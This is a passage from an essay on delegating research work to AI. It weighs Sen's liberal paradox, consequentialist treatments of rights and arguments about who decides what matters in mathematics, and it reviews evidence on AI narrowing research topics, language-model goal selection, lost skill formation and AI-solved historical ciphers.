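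Describing the outcomes more fully can account for who chose the split, but it changes what a manager can do with the formula. "An equal split that the staff chose" becomes a different outcome from "an equal split that the software imposed", and gets a higher number. Sen thought that maximization could accommodate such preferences if people formulated it properly. But the manager can't produce a split that the staff chose by imposing it on them. She can only hand over the decision and accept the result. If she expects them to choose the equal split, handing over the decision would mean 75 fewer findings, so she should do it if the benefits to the staff, including the benefit of deciding for themselves, are worth more than those findings. She can use the formula to decide whether to hand over the decision, but the staff still have to choose the split.

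Sen also observed that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. A laboratory must fill next week's schedule even if nobody there knows how many findings an hour of human work on ideas is worth. Suppose the director is sure only that it is worth more than 1 and less than 2. She can reject a plan in which people spend 50 hours on ideas and are idle for the other 50, because it yields about 342 findings and another plan yields 425 with the same 50 hours on ideas. But she can't say whether people should spend all their time on checks or all of it on ideas, because checks are better if an hour on ideas is worth 1.2 findings and worse if it is worth 1.8.

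Economists call an option *maximal* if no other option is better, and *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other. This director has several maximal options and no optimal one. She still has to pick one, and the measure won't justify that choice over the others. Thinking harder might narrow the range of trade-offs she would accept, but when she is weighing curiosity against lives, the range could stay wide for a long time.

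### Freedom and unanimous preference

Sometimes people can't put everything they value into one ranking, however well they know their own minds. Sen (1970) showed this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* with an example about two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes.

One man is a prude. He would most like nobody to read the book, but if someone must, he would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The other man is lewd. He would most like the prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and thinks the worst outcome is that nobody does. Now compare the three outcomes in pairs:

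1. *The prude reads it, or nobody does.* What the prude reads is his own business and he would rather not, so it is better that nobody reads it.
2. *The lewd man reads it, or nobody does.* This is the lewd man's business and he wants to, so it is better that he reads it.
3. *The prude reads it, or the lewd man does.* Both men prefer that the prude reads it, so that is better.

So it is better for the prude to read the book than for the lewd man to read it, better for the lewd man to read it than for nobody to, and better for nobody to read it than for the prude to. Whichever of these outcomes the two men choose, another is better.

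The problem also arises without prudes. Geist (2009), in a presentation also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, sets out the general theorem about three conditions on a method for turning individual preferences into a social ranking. The method must work whatever people prefer. If everyone prefers one option to another, it must rank the preferred option higher, a condition named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. And at least two people must each decide the ranking of at least one pair of options, which is a very small amount of freedom. No method can meet all three conditions and always leave a best option. The proof derives a contradiction like the one above for each way the two people's pairs of options can overlap.

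An objective function gives every option a number, so its ranking of the options can't be circular. Any objective function for these two men must therefore either override one man's choice about his own reading or go against something they both want. A defender of the better measure can accept this, since measures often involve trade-offs, but she can't promise that a good enough measure will fully respect each person's freedom as well as their shared preferences.

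Something similar could happen in research. Suppose a mathematics institute has one licence for an AI system that proves theorems. Vera avoids AI and would like the licence to go unused. If someone has to use it, she would rather it were her, because she would explain its proofs, whereas Leo would post a hundred that nobody can follow. Leo would most like Vera to use it, because he thinks it would change her mind. His second choice is to use it himself, and his last is for it to go unused. If each is free to decide whether to use AI, Vera declines and Leo takes the licence, although both would have preferred Vera to take it.

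People often reply to Sen that society can ignore the prude's preference about what others read because it is none of his business. Geist notes that the preference may come from concern about what the other man will do after reading the book, rather than from nosiness. Such concern is even more plausible in research. Leo's proofs may clog up the field Vera has to work in, so it is hard to tell her that his methods are none of her business.

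Geist credits Allan Gibbard with an easier way out, which is that people needn't exercise their rights. Vera would do better to take the licence herself, and a conversation with Leo might be enough to persuade her. But she has to make that choice herself. If a manager works out that she would be better off with the licence and assigns it to her, the manager has overridden her freedom.

List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, extends the problem to Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A biologist who can study what she likes, but only as long as the company that runs her AI system lets her, isn't free in this sense. List argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's, so it can also conflict with unanimous preference. As with Sen's version, the conflict can't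 easily be avoided by assuming that people won't have the preferences that cause it.

Still, Sen's theorem has limited bearing on the division of research. It concerns cases where everyone agrees that one outcome is better but freedom leads to another. In the hardest disputes about delegation, people disagree about which outcome is better. Patients want the drug sooner and researchers want to keep some of the work, so the Pareto condition doesn't apply and the theorem can't show which group should give way.

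### Predicting a decision and making it

Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that an AI system with a perfect understanding of human values might find the right measure of value on people's behalf. Scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, so an AI system that took everyone's preferences into account might serve the public better.

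They grant that an AI system could know people's values, but deny that this would settle what people should pursue. They draw on Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), in which the people affected deliberate together to decide which questions are significant. Even if the AI system chose correctly, they argue, its choice would bypass the process by which a community decides what it cares about.

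Heidari and Mohseni use an election as an analogy. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted. Heidari and Mohseni think decisions about research priorities, and about what major findings mean for people, get their authority in the same way. This part of their argument relies most heavily on collective self-determination.

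Their reply combines a claim about accuracy with a claim about authority. Suppose 60% of a citizens' assembly would fund cancer research ahead of dementia research when it first meets, but only 45% would after a week of hearings. An AI system that only polled people at the start would get the answer wrong. A perfect system would predict the 45%, so its answer would be accurate even though people form their values by deliberating. It would still lack authority, which is the only claim the election analogy supports.

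How much authority a decision needs depends on how far it binds people who disagree with it. An election determines who may tax and imprison people, whereas a private foundation can legitimately fund beetle research without asking anyone. Public research budgets fall in between. Heidari and Mohseni allow for this by reserving full deliberation for important decisions, as legislatures do, and letting people delegate routine ones.

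The analogy with cancelling an election also makes current practice look more democratic than it is. When a small committee sets a country's research priorities, an AI system would replace the judgement of a few experts with an accurate forecast of what the public would want, which some democrats might prefer. Heidari and Mohseni concede that human direction can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests, but reply that the committee's failings are a reason to include more people. Under their proposal, people could still adopt the AI system's agenda, judging it by standards they had set themselves, and would have to disclose any decision to override it.

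Even an accurate measure of value may not settle the choice, because people's values may depend on the division they work under. Suppose researchers who are used to having ideas think an hour of it is worth 2 findings, while researchers who have only ever done checks think it is worth 1. If the threshold for leaving ideas to people is 1.5 findings, an institute using either division could consult its staff and conclude that its current division is the right one. A perfect AI system could predict both results, but someone would still have to judge whose preferences should count.

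### What nobody measures

These difficulties would arise even with an ideal measure. Institutions have to use real ones, and tend to leave out whatever they can't count.

Leaving something out of a measure of value gives it a value of zero. Suppose an hour of human ideas is really worth 2 findings, but an institute can't measure this and so counts only findings. It will put everyone on checks, for a true value of 500, when putting everyone on ideas would have been worth 550. It will do this even if its managers all agree that having ideas is worth something.

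A bad measure of value can be worse than no measure. If the institute tried to measure human direction by counting the research questions that a named person had endorsed, the researcher who rubber-stamped the most AI suggestions would score highest. Heidari and Mohseni expect familiar measures to fail in a similar way. Once correct papers take little effort to produce, the number of papers is a poor measure of what a researcher contributed. Universities that measure mentoring by papers written with students can also easily overstate it when AI does much of the work.

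Proposals for better measures would have evaluators read a few works chosen by the researcher, and have doctoral students defend their methods aloud. Both rely on people who know the subject and can notice something they weren't told to look for. They also take time, which is one reason institutions switched to counting papers.

An institute could also set a rule, such as reserving 20 of the 100 human hours for people's own ideas, which would mean 30 fewer findings. People who would never agree on how many findings such an hour is worth can agree on a rule, as they have with weekends. The rule may still imply a value, as a defender of the better measure will say, because whoever stops at 20 hours must think the next one isn't worth losing 1.5 findings.

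This objection counts against the formulas that institutions would probably use, not against a perfect one. But nobody will ever have a perfect formula, so this may be the most important objection in practice.

### Ranking rights as outcomes

Philosophers have had much the same argument about morality as a whole. Act-consequentialists think an act is right if no alternative would have a better outcome. Their critics reply that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Some consequentialists have tried to incorporate their critics' views into their own theory, which is known as consequentializing. The method, as Portmore (2007) describes it in *Consequentializing moral theories*, is to take whatever the rival theory counts as relevant to whether an act is right and treat it as relevant to how good the outcome is. If breaking promises is wrong,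 an outcome that includes a broken promise is worse for that reason.

The recipe works for research as well. If people have a right to choose their own questions, an outcome in which a funder overrides them is worse, and the formula can include a penalty for it. But a simple penalty isn't always enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, Bert and Carl, who have all made promises. Most people think Abe shouldn't break his promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, even though two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentializers therefore let the ranking vary from person to person. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank breaking one himself as worse than two other people breaking theirs. Likewise, a funder who takes autonomy seriously wouldn't override one laboratory's choice of question to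 stop two other funders from doing the same.

Consequentializers can also allow an agent to do less than the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version that ranks acts in two ways. The first ranking counts only the benefits to other people, while the second counts everyone's benefits but gives the agent's own ten times the weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both.

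Suppose that when a researcher spends an hour on ideas instead of checks, other people lose 1.5 findings and she gains a benefit worth 0.3. On the first ranking, she should do checks. On the second, her benefit is multiplied by ten and counts as 3, so she should work on ideas. Each choice is better on one ranking, so she may do either. This fits how most people think about careers, but it means that no single division of labour is optimal. The encyclopedia also notes that the weight of ten seems arbitrary.

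Consequentialism becomes less distinctive as it accommodates more moral views. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) observes that if every moral theory could be turned into a form of consequentialism, consequentialism would have no content. He argues that some can't be. The worry is even stronger for a research manager who wants advice. If she has to know which division is right before she can write a formula that selects it, the formula can't guide her.

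She could get some guidance by basing the formula on easy cases and applying it to harder ones. Suppose the staff agree to give up 1 finding for each hour they spend having ideas on one project, and refuse to give up 2 on another. They apparently value an hour of ideas at between 1 and 2 findings. If having the ideas on a new project would mean giving up 4 findings an hour, they should do the checks instead, and if it would mean giving up half a finding, they should have the ideas. They can settle both cases without another meeting, though not a case where they would give up 1.5. The objection that the formula is useless therefore applies only if people adjust it after every decision so that whatever they did comes out best.

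A formula that always identifies the right act may still give the wrong reason why it is right. James Dreier argues that a moral theory and its consequentialized version are merely "notational variants" if they approve of exactly the same acts. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, replies that moral theories also try to explain *why* acts are right, and that consequentializing a theory may lose that explanation. It can also require strange values. For example, someone who thinks she must never lie, whatever the stakes, has to treat her own lies as infinitely worse than other people's.

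Schroeder mentions Frances Kamm's view that people have a status that makes it wrong to violate them. A person who is violated still has that status, so assigning negative value to violations isn't the same as respecting it. A researcher might see her freedom to choose her questions the same way. If her funder leaves her alone only because interfering would lose 80 findings and gain 75, she has the freedom she wanted, but she may well think he misunderstands why she should have it.

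### Who decides what matters in mathematics

In most fields, people can judge a result partly by its practical use. Many theorems have none, so in mathematics it is unusually clear that somebody has to decide which results are worth having. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that people should make that decision. He published the essay on Scott Aaronson's blog in December.

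Braverman points out that all true theorems have the same logical status. Some are more significant than others because people value them more. Mathematicians could mostly avoid discussing this while proofs were hard to find, because a result counted as important if it solved a famous problem or made progress towards one. Now that AI systems can supply proofs on demand, difficulty is no longer a guide to importance, and mathematicians have to say openly what they think is worth doing.

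Outsiders may accuse them of moving the goalposts, but Braverman answers that this is part of their job. If someone learned to make gold and its price collapsed the same day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, he writes, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". His point would stand even if AI systems became better than people at proposing good questions, because people aren't competing with AI over what people care about.

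This seems right, but it implies less than one might hope. An AI system could predict what mathematicians will value, just as a good trader can predict the price of gold without setting it. Significance also isn't entirely up to mathematicians. It depends partly on facts, such as whether a theorem implies a hundred others, and an AI system may be the first to notice them. But the AI system can't make people care about such theorems.

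Braverman also complains that people keep asking what will happen to mathematics, when they should ask what they want to happen. As he puts it, "a forecast is not a plan". Likewise, if a researcher is wondering whether to spend the year on an old problem and an AI system predicts that she will, she still has to decide, even if she decides to defer to the forecast.

A defender of the better measure can accept almost all of this, including Braverman's explanation of why an objective function has to come from people. Once people have said what they value, AI systems could still do all the work. Braverman's case for people continuing to do mathematics themselves therefore depends on his further claim that a community can judge value credibly only if many of its members are active in the field. That is plausible, since people who had never proved anything might find it hard to say which proofs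 were beautiful. But film critics can judge films without making them, and nobody yet knows how many working mathematicians a community would need.

It also matters who counts as "us." If taxpayers value an hour of human mathematics less than mathematicians do, Braverman's argument does not give either group the right to decide its value for the other.

### Words and real disagreements

Some of the dispute is about words. Suppose two people both want the division with 425 findings. One calls it optimal because she counts the 50 hours of human ideas as part of the output. The other calls it less efficient but more desirable because he counts only findings. If they would also make the same choice in every other case, their disagreement makes no practical difference. His description has the advantage of keeping the 75 lost findings in view, which someone waiting for one of them would probably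 want.

If one person thinks an hour of human ideas is worth 1 finding and another thinks it is worth 2, they have a real disagreement that no definition of "optimal" will settle. The better measure helps them see what they disagree about, but they still have to find out how much output they would actually give up.

Heidari and Mohseni may also disagree with a defender of the better measure about who should make the choice. Suppose an AI system worked out, correctly, that after a year of debate the public would choose the division with 425 findings. Someone who cares only about getting the right division would adopt it immediately, without the debate. Heidari and Mohseni would want people to have the debate anyway. The defender could agree with them by adding the value of the debate to her formula, but she would then have to leave the choice to the people in the debate, who might choose a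 different division than she expects.

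## Whether delegation narrows the questions asked and the people who ask them

In the worked example, fifty hours of human ideas could mean fifty people each spending an hour on their own question, or one specialist spending all fifty hours on a single question. Both produce the same number of findings. But people who value curiosity, for its own sake or for what it leads to, may care a great deal about the difference. They want broad-based curiosity, meaning inquiry into a wide range of questions by a wide range of people.

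Delegation could let far more people do research while narrowing the range of questions they ask. If a million amateurs used the same AI system to pick research topics, they might all work on the same few hundred questions.

### Why efficiency favours some variety

Efficiency doesn't require everyone to do the same thing. In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how scientists should divide themselves between rival methods of solving one problem. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. He argued that the community can do better if some of its members use the less promising method.

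Suppose four chemists are trying to find a chemical structure. There is a 60% chance that crystallography can work at all and, independently, a 40% chance that model building can. If a method can work, each chemist who uses it has a 50% chance of finding the structure.

| Chemists on crystallography | Chemists on models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 56% |
| 3 | 1 | 62% |
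| 2 | 2 | 61.5% |
| 0 | 4 | 37.5% |

A chemist who joins three crystallographers raises the chance of success by less than 4 percentage points, because the other three will probably find the structure if their method works. The same chemist would raise it by 9.5 points as the only model builder.

Each chemist will correctly judge crystallography to be the better method, but if they all act on that judgment, they get only the 56% chance of success. Kitcher suggested that ambition can help. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure first, and that when both methods succeed, each is equally likely to get there first. A chemist who shares crystallography with three others has about a 14% chance of the prize, and nearly 15% if she switches to models. She switches, nobody else gains by following her, and the chemists end up with the best division even though they want only the prize.

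AI agents don't need a prize, since a manager can assign one of them to model building. PrimeScientist, the search software described earlier, does something similar when it returns to less promising plans early in a project. But the table assumes that the four chemists succeed or fail independently. If they are copies of one AI system, and those using the same method make exactly the same attempt, extra copies on a method add nothing. The chance of success is then 30% if all four use crystallography and 44% if they split between the two methods. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes this danger of correlated errors and shared blind spots in AI-assisted research. A manager who cares only about output therefore has a reason to pay for different AI systems, or for a few people who think differently from all of them.

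So efficiency favours variety in how people and AI attack a problem. But Kitcher's chemists have only one problem, which somebody has already decided is worth solving. How many different problems people and AI work on is a separate question.

### Has AI narrowed the range of topics?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, since published in Nature, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to judge from the title and abstract whether a paper used AI, and it identified about 311,000 that did (0.75%).

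Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using software that maps each paper to a point, placing papers on similar subjects close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how widely the points in each batch were spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so Hao and colleagues describe scientists gathering around popular topics in "lonely crowds".

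Researchers examined why scientists used AI on some topics more than others. The amount of available data helped explain the difference, but a topic's popularity and funding explained almost none of it. The researchers worry that scientists will neglect questions for which data are scarce, such as how natural phenomena originated.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. For example, ambitious scientists may both adopt AI early and publish more, though adopters' advantage remained when the comparison was limited to scientists with similar early careers. Most of the evidence also concerns the use of machine learning before chatbots, and the results for recent language models are preliminary.

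The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers 4.63% less ground than it used to. If ten earthquake specialists use AI to write three times as many papers about earthquakes, other geologists still study glaciers and volcanoes. Science narrows only if people leave those other topics. The career advantages might draw them away, but this comparison can't show whether they have left.

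More recent studies have had mixed results. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that papers using AI were generally concentrated in fewer topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared whole fields before and after language models became popular. The range of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. In the health and life sciences, it was already shrinking and shrank faster after 2022. The timing fits the arrival of language models but doesn't show that they caused the faster decline.

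However, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists, most of them biomedical, have worked across more fields since language models spread. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tends to score higher on measures of novelty.

These results can all be true. Four biologists who each study a different organ cover four organs. If AI helps each of them study two, but they all choose the heart and the brain, the group covers only two organs even though each biologist studies more than before.

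AI can also widen a field by supplying data that nobody had. AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins whose shapes were unknown. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on those proteins then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This supports Hao and colleagues' explanation, since in both cases scientists seem to follow the data. But Hill and Stein found that early-stage drug development had not yet shifted towards the neglected proteins.

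### How good AI changes how far scientists reach

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans offers a theory of why AI might make scientists less ambitious for a while and then more so. In his model, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. A scientist chooses how far beyond the last known answer to go. Other people then use the known answers to guess the ones in between, and their guesses get worse as the gap widens.

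AI can perfectly fill a gap between known points only if the gap is narrow enough, and it can't predict beyond the last known point. In Gans's example, researchers have tested a drug at 10 and 50 milligrams, and AI can predict its effect at 30 milligrams but not at 100.

Without AI, a discovery at distance *d* is worth *d* − *d*²/6*q*, where *q* is the most uncertainty people will tolerate and still act on a guess. The second term is the cost of bad guesses. If AI can fill the gap, that term disappears and the discovery is worth *d*. Let *q* be 10, and let research cost almost nothing:

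| Widest gap AI can fill | How far the scientist goes | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

When AI is weak, the scientist is better off ignoring it. When it is moderately capable, she stops short of where she would have gone alone so that it can fill the gap behind her. Gans calls this working "to the AI". When AI is highly capable, she can go further than she would have alone. The middle case disappears if research is expensive enough.

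Gans considers the shorter step an efficiency gain, and by his measure it is, because people get 20 units of value instead of 15. But his measure counts how well people can act on what scientists know, so it would leave out the loss to someone who was simply curious about what lay at 30.

The model may not fit current AI very well. It assumes that AI only fills gaps between known answers, which is hard to reconcile with AI's recent work in mathematics. It also assumes that scientists still do all the research themselves, while AI helps people use the results. The model therefore describes scientists whose readers use AI, and applies less to scientists who delegate their own work.

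In another model, the effects come in the opposite order. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, so firms at first become more adventurous. But AI also helps their competitors. Once it does enough of the work, competitors are likely to overtake any innovation so quickly that risky, radical ones are no longer profitable, and under certain conditions firms return to small improvements. The paper shows that firms can then be less adventurous than would be best for society.

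Scientists in Gans's model gain from being useful, while firms in Bazzichi and colleagues' model gain from staying ahead. AI's effect on ambition seems to depend at least as much on what researchers gain from a discovery as on what AI can do.

### What language models choose to learn

If people also let AI choose the questions, the range of questions will depend on what AI tends to choose. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After some practice, players took 144 turns, each time choosing a potion, guessing its recipe and learning whether they were right. They then took a surprise test on all the potions. People got nothing extra for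 learning the recipes, so those who explored did so largely out of interest.

Molinaro and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied each player's choices were. Entropy is 0 for a player who always tries the same potion and about 1.79 for one who tries all six equally often.

| Player | Variety of goals | Correct during the game | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
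| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it again and again. It had the most successful brews but learned little about the other potions. Claude was also repetitive, but unsuccessful. Gemini came close to the human average for variety and learned nearly everything. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, chose a fair variety of potions but learned few recipes. Runs of the same model also tended to behave alike, whereas people differed a good deal.

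A game with six potions is very different from scientific research, and all five models date from 2025. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the test with a later model, GPT-5.4, which played the same on-screen version as the people. But the large gap between Gemini and GPT-5 shows that repetitiveness isn't a fixed property of language models.

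### Would telling AI to vary its questions help?

Molinaro and colleagues tried two ways to make the models more varied. When they asked three of the models to reason step by step, Gemini's variety rose to 1.70, slightly above the human average, and Qwen's rose to 0.73, but GPT-5's fell to 0.04. Asking the models to behave like the students in the original experiment left GPT-5's variety at 0.08.

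The researchers didn't order the models to try every potion, though that would surely have worked. A few lines of code that tried each potion in turn would get the maximum variety score of 1.79, well above people's scores, without being curious about anything. A high score is therefore poor evidence of curiosity, but a laboratory that only wants AI to cover more topics doesn't need it to be curious.

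Research has no fixed list of six questions to choose from, so somebody must say how the questions should differ. An AI system told only to vary its questions could propose the same genetic study in fifty different tissues. It also can't include questions it doesn't come up with. Better models may help. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, models without step-by-step reasoning proposed research ideas that resembled one another's, while reasoning models proposed a significantly more diverse range. The comparison between reasoning models and people was inconclusive.

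An instruction can't supply missing data either. If AI works best on topics with plenty of data, telling it to study the origin of life won't provide samples from four billion years ago. Hao and colleagues think AI should help scientists make new kinds of observation as well as analyse existing data. With varied instructions, several different models and money for new data, a laboratory could probably prevent much of the narrowing in questions, but this wouldn't increase the number of people who are curious about them.

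### What people fail to learn

Asking good questions in a field usually requires knowing how some of its work is done. Delegating that work to AI could stop newcomers from learning how to do it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 software developers, who had to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask for help from an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

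InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. This is a fairly large difference, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The biggest gap was in debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it. However, everyone with AI finished both programs within the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 people without it didn't.

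Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the developers with AI by how they used it:

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
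| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Developers who used AI to understand the library did about as well as those without AI, or better. This suggests that the loss comes from handing the thinking to AI. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more eager to learn. The 86% is also the average of only two people.

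The experiment lasted about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. A developer with a month to learn Trio might use AI differently. But newer AI agents can do the whole job without any conversation, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with them.

Nobody yet knows how far this happens outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of professionals' AI use mostly cover people who already have the relevant skills. Randomized trials can measure learning, but they have been small.

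Newcomers may also have fewer places to learn. Hao and colleagues found that teams writing AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the number of established scientists fell much less. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to end up leading research than those who didn't. AI may therefore help the careers of those who enter research while reducing the number who enter, although this evidence too is only correlational.

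### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors got worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

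A fall of 6 percentage points is alarming if AI caused it. But the study wasn't randomized, and the review notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but afterwards they were not significantly better or worse than at the start.

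The two studies measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were working without AI while their clinics also used it routinely, and they may have relaxed their attention in a way that people don't when AI is gone for good. If so, they would have lost a habit more than a skill. The evidence that AI erodes expertise is weak so far, and weaker than the evidence that it can stop people from learning something new. Spotting polyps is also a narrow visual skill, and someone could lose it and still think of interesting questions about bowel disease.

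### A research team for everyone

AI may bring in many more people than it shuts out. In *AI-Supervisor*, Long (2026) argues that research on AI follows the priorities of a few institutions because only they can provide the supervision people need, which includes telling them what others have already tried, which problems are open and whether their evidence is good enough. Even doctoral students often have to accept a topic that comes with the funding. Long proposes giving every individual their own AI research team, so that research can follow personal curiosity.

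AI-Supervisor is an attempt to build such a team. A user describes an interest in plain language and needs no expertise. AI agents then read the literature, rerun published methods to see where they fail, look in other fields for fixes, test the results and write a paper.

Lack of supervision is a barrier to doing research, and an AI supervisor could help a small-town schoolteacher who has no chance of joining a laboratory. But it isn't clear how much of the curiosity in Long's system is the user's. The user chooses a topic, and the agents work out which gap in it to study. If 10,000 people enter the same topic, the system could send many of them to the same gap. A user who delegates everything is also in the position of the developers who had AI write all their code, and might publish a paper without being able to explain it or think of the next question.

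Long says the solution isn't to give everyone more computing power. But his system does more with a larger AI budget, so a wealthy user could still investigate far more than a poor one.

### The ciphers of autumn 2026

Amateurs have already made discoveries this way. According to *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, an AI engineer named Carter Church found a coded letter from 1809 in an online archive. Napoleon had ordered it sent to one of his generals, and nobody had deciphered it since. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke the cipher in six hours. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops.

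Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He spent some evenings on the letter and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to check the solution. Delegating nearly all the work didn't spoil the discovery for Church, who felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement" when he saw the result.

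This is a good case for Long's side. People could have broken the cipher by hand in a few weeks, but historians had more important things to do. AI and a curious outsider did work that the experts would probably have left undone, and nobody had to give up other research for it.

But many other people had the same idea. Tomokiyo said in October that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. He was excited to see the old problems solved but had "mixed feelings" because it had been so easy, and a fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Some hard ciphers may stay unsolved for years because AI has too little related material to work with, but those are also the ones a beginner is least likely to solve.

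AI can bring some people into a hobby and shut others out. In a made-up example, hobbyists have a list of 100 unsolved ciphers and solve four a year, so the list would last 25 years. Then 60 newcomers use AI to solve one each in a month, which is more people than would have solved one in the next decade. But the 40 ciphers left are all hard, and someone who discovers the hobby five years later may find none they can be the first to solve.

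Historians only gain from the same month, because a deciphered letter raises new questions about the people in it. AI is doing this on a much larger scale by transcribing old documents. Julie Claustre leads a project that has used AI to read 14,600 pages of medieval records from Notre-Dame in Paris, which would have taken several decades by hand. She says it allows "inquiries that were not previously possible". So AI can use up one community's problems while giving another more than it can handle. The codebreakers could take up history, but many of them enjoyed the codebreaking itself.

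### The breadth that output pays for

Someone who cared only about findings would still fund a variety of methods, for the reason Kitcher gave. They would also fund a variety of questions, to the extent that they expected some of them to lead to results that count by their measure. Bush's point that nobody can tell in advance which project will be useful also applies to AI's projects. But such a funder would have no reason to support a question whose answer has no value by that measure, however many people wondered about it.

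A laboratory that aims only for output has much less reason to spread the work across many people. Suppose each person needs 10 hours of training before they can do anything useful, and the laboratory can pay for 100 hours. One person will do 90 hours of research, five people will do 50 between them, and ten people will do none. A few specialists will produce more unless the extra people notice things that the others miss, which they sometimes do. In Li and colleagues' study of theory building, pooling predictions helped people more than it helped AI systems because the people differed more from one another. But a few dozen people may be enough for that, and a measure of output doesn't count wider public knowledge, even if a democracy depends on it.

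Cheap access to AI is different because companies sell it to anyone who will pay, so Church could read his letter without anyone designing a programme for amateurs. An efficient system will often let amateurs in as a by-product, but it won't make sure that they learn anything or have anything left to discover. If AI can decipher a letter now, a funder who counts deciphered letters has no reason to save it for a beginner who might enjoy deciphering it next year. The hobbyists could agree to save it themselves, but a historian would then have to wait to find out what it said.

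## How much output people would give up

In 1973, Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field of AI, asked whether organizations should make "a deliberate sacrifice of effectiveness and efficiency" so that people would find their work rewarding and enjoyable. He was writing about how information technology would affect organizations. Until then, he observed, theorists had mostly studied how to divide work efficiently and coordinate the parts.

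Anyone who answers yes to his question still has to say how much output to sacrifice. Nobody seems to have measured how much people would give up in research, but there is evidence about what they give up for similar things.

### Enjoyment against accuracy

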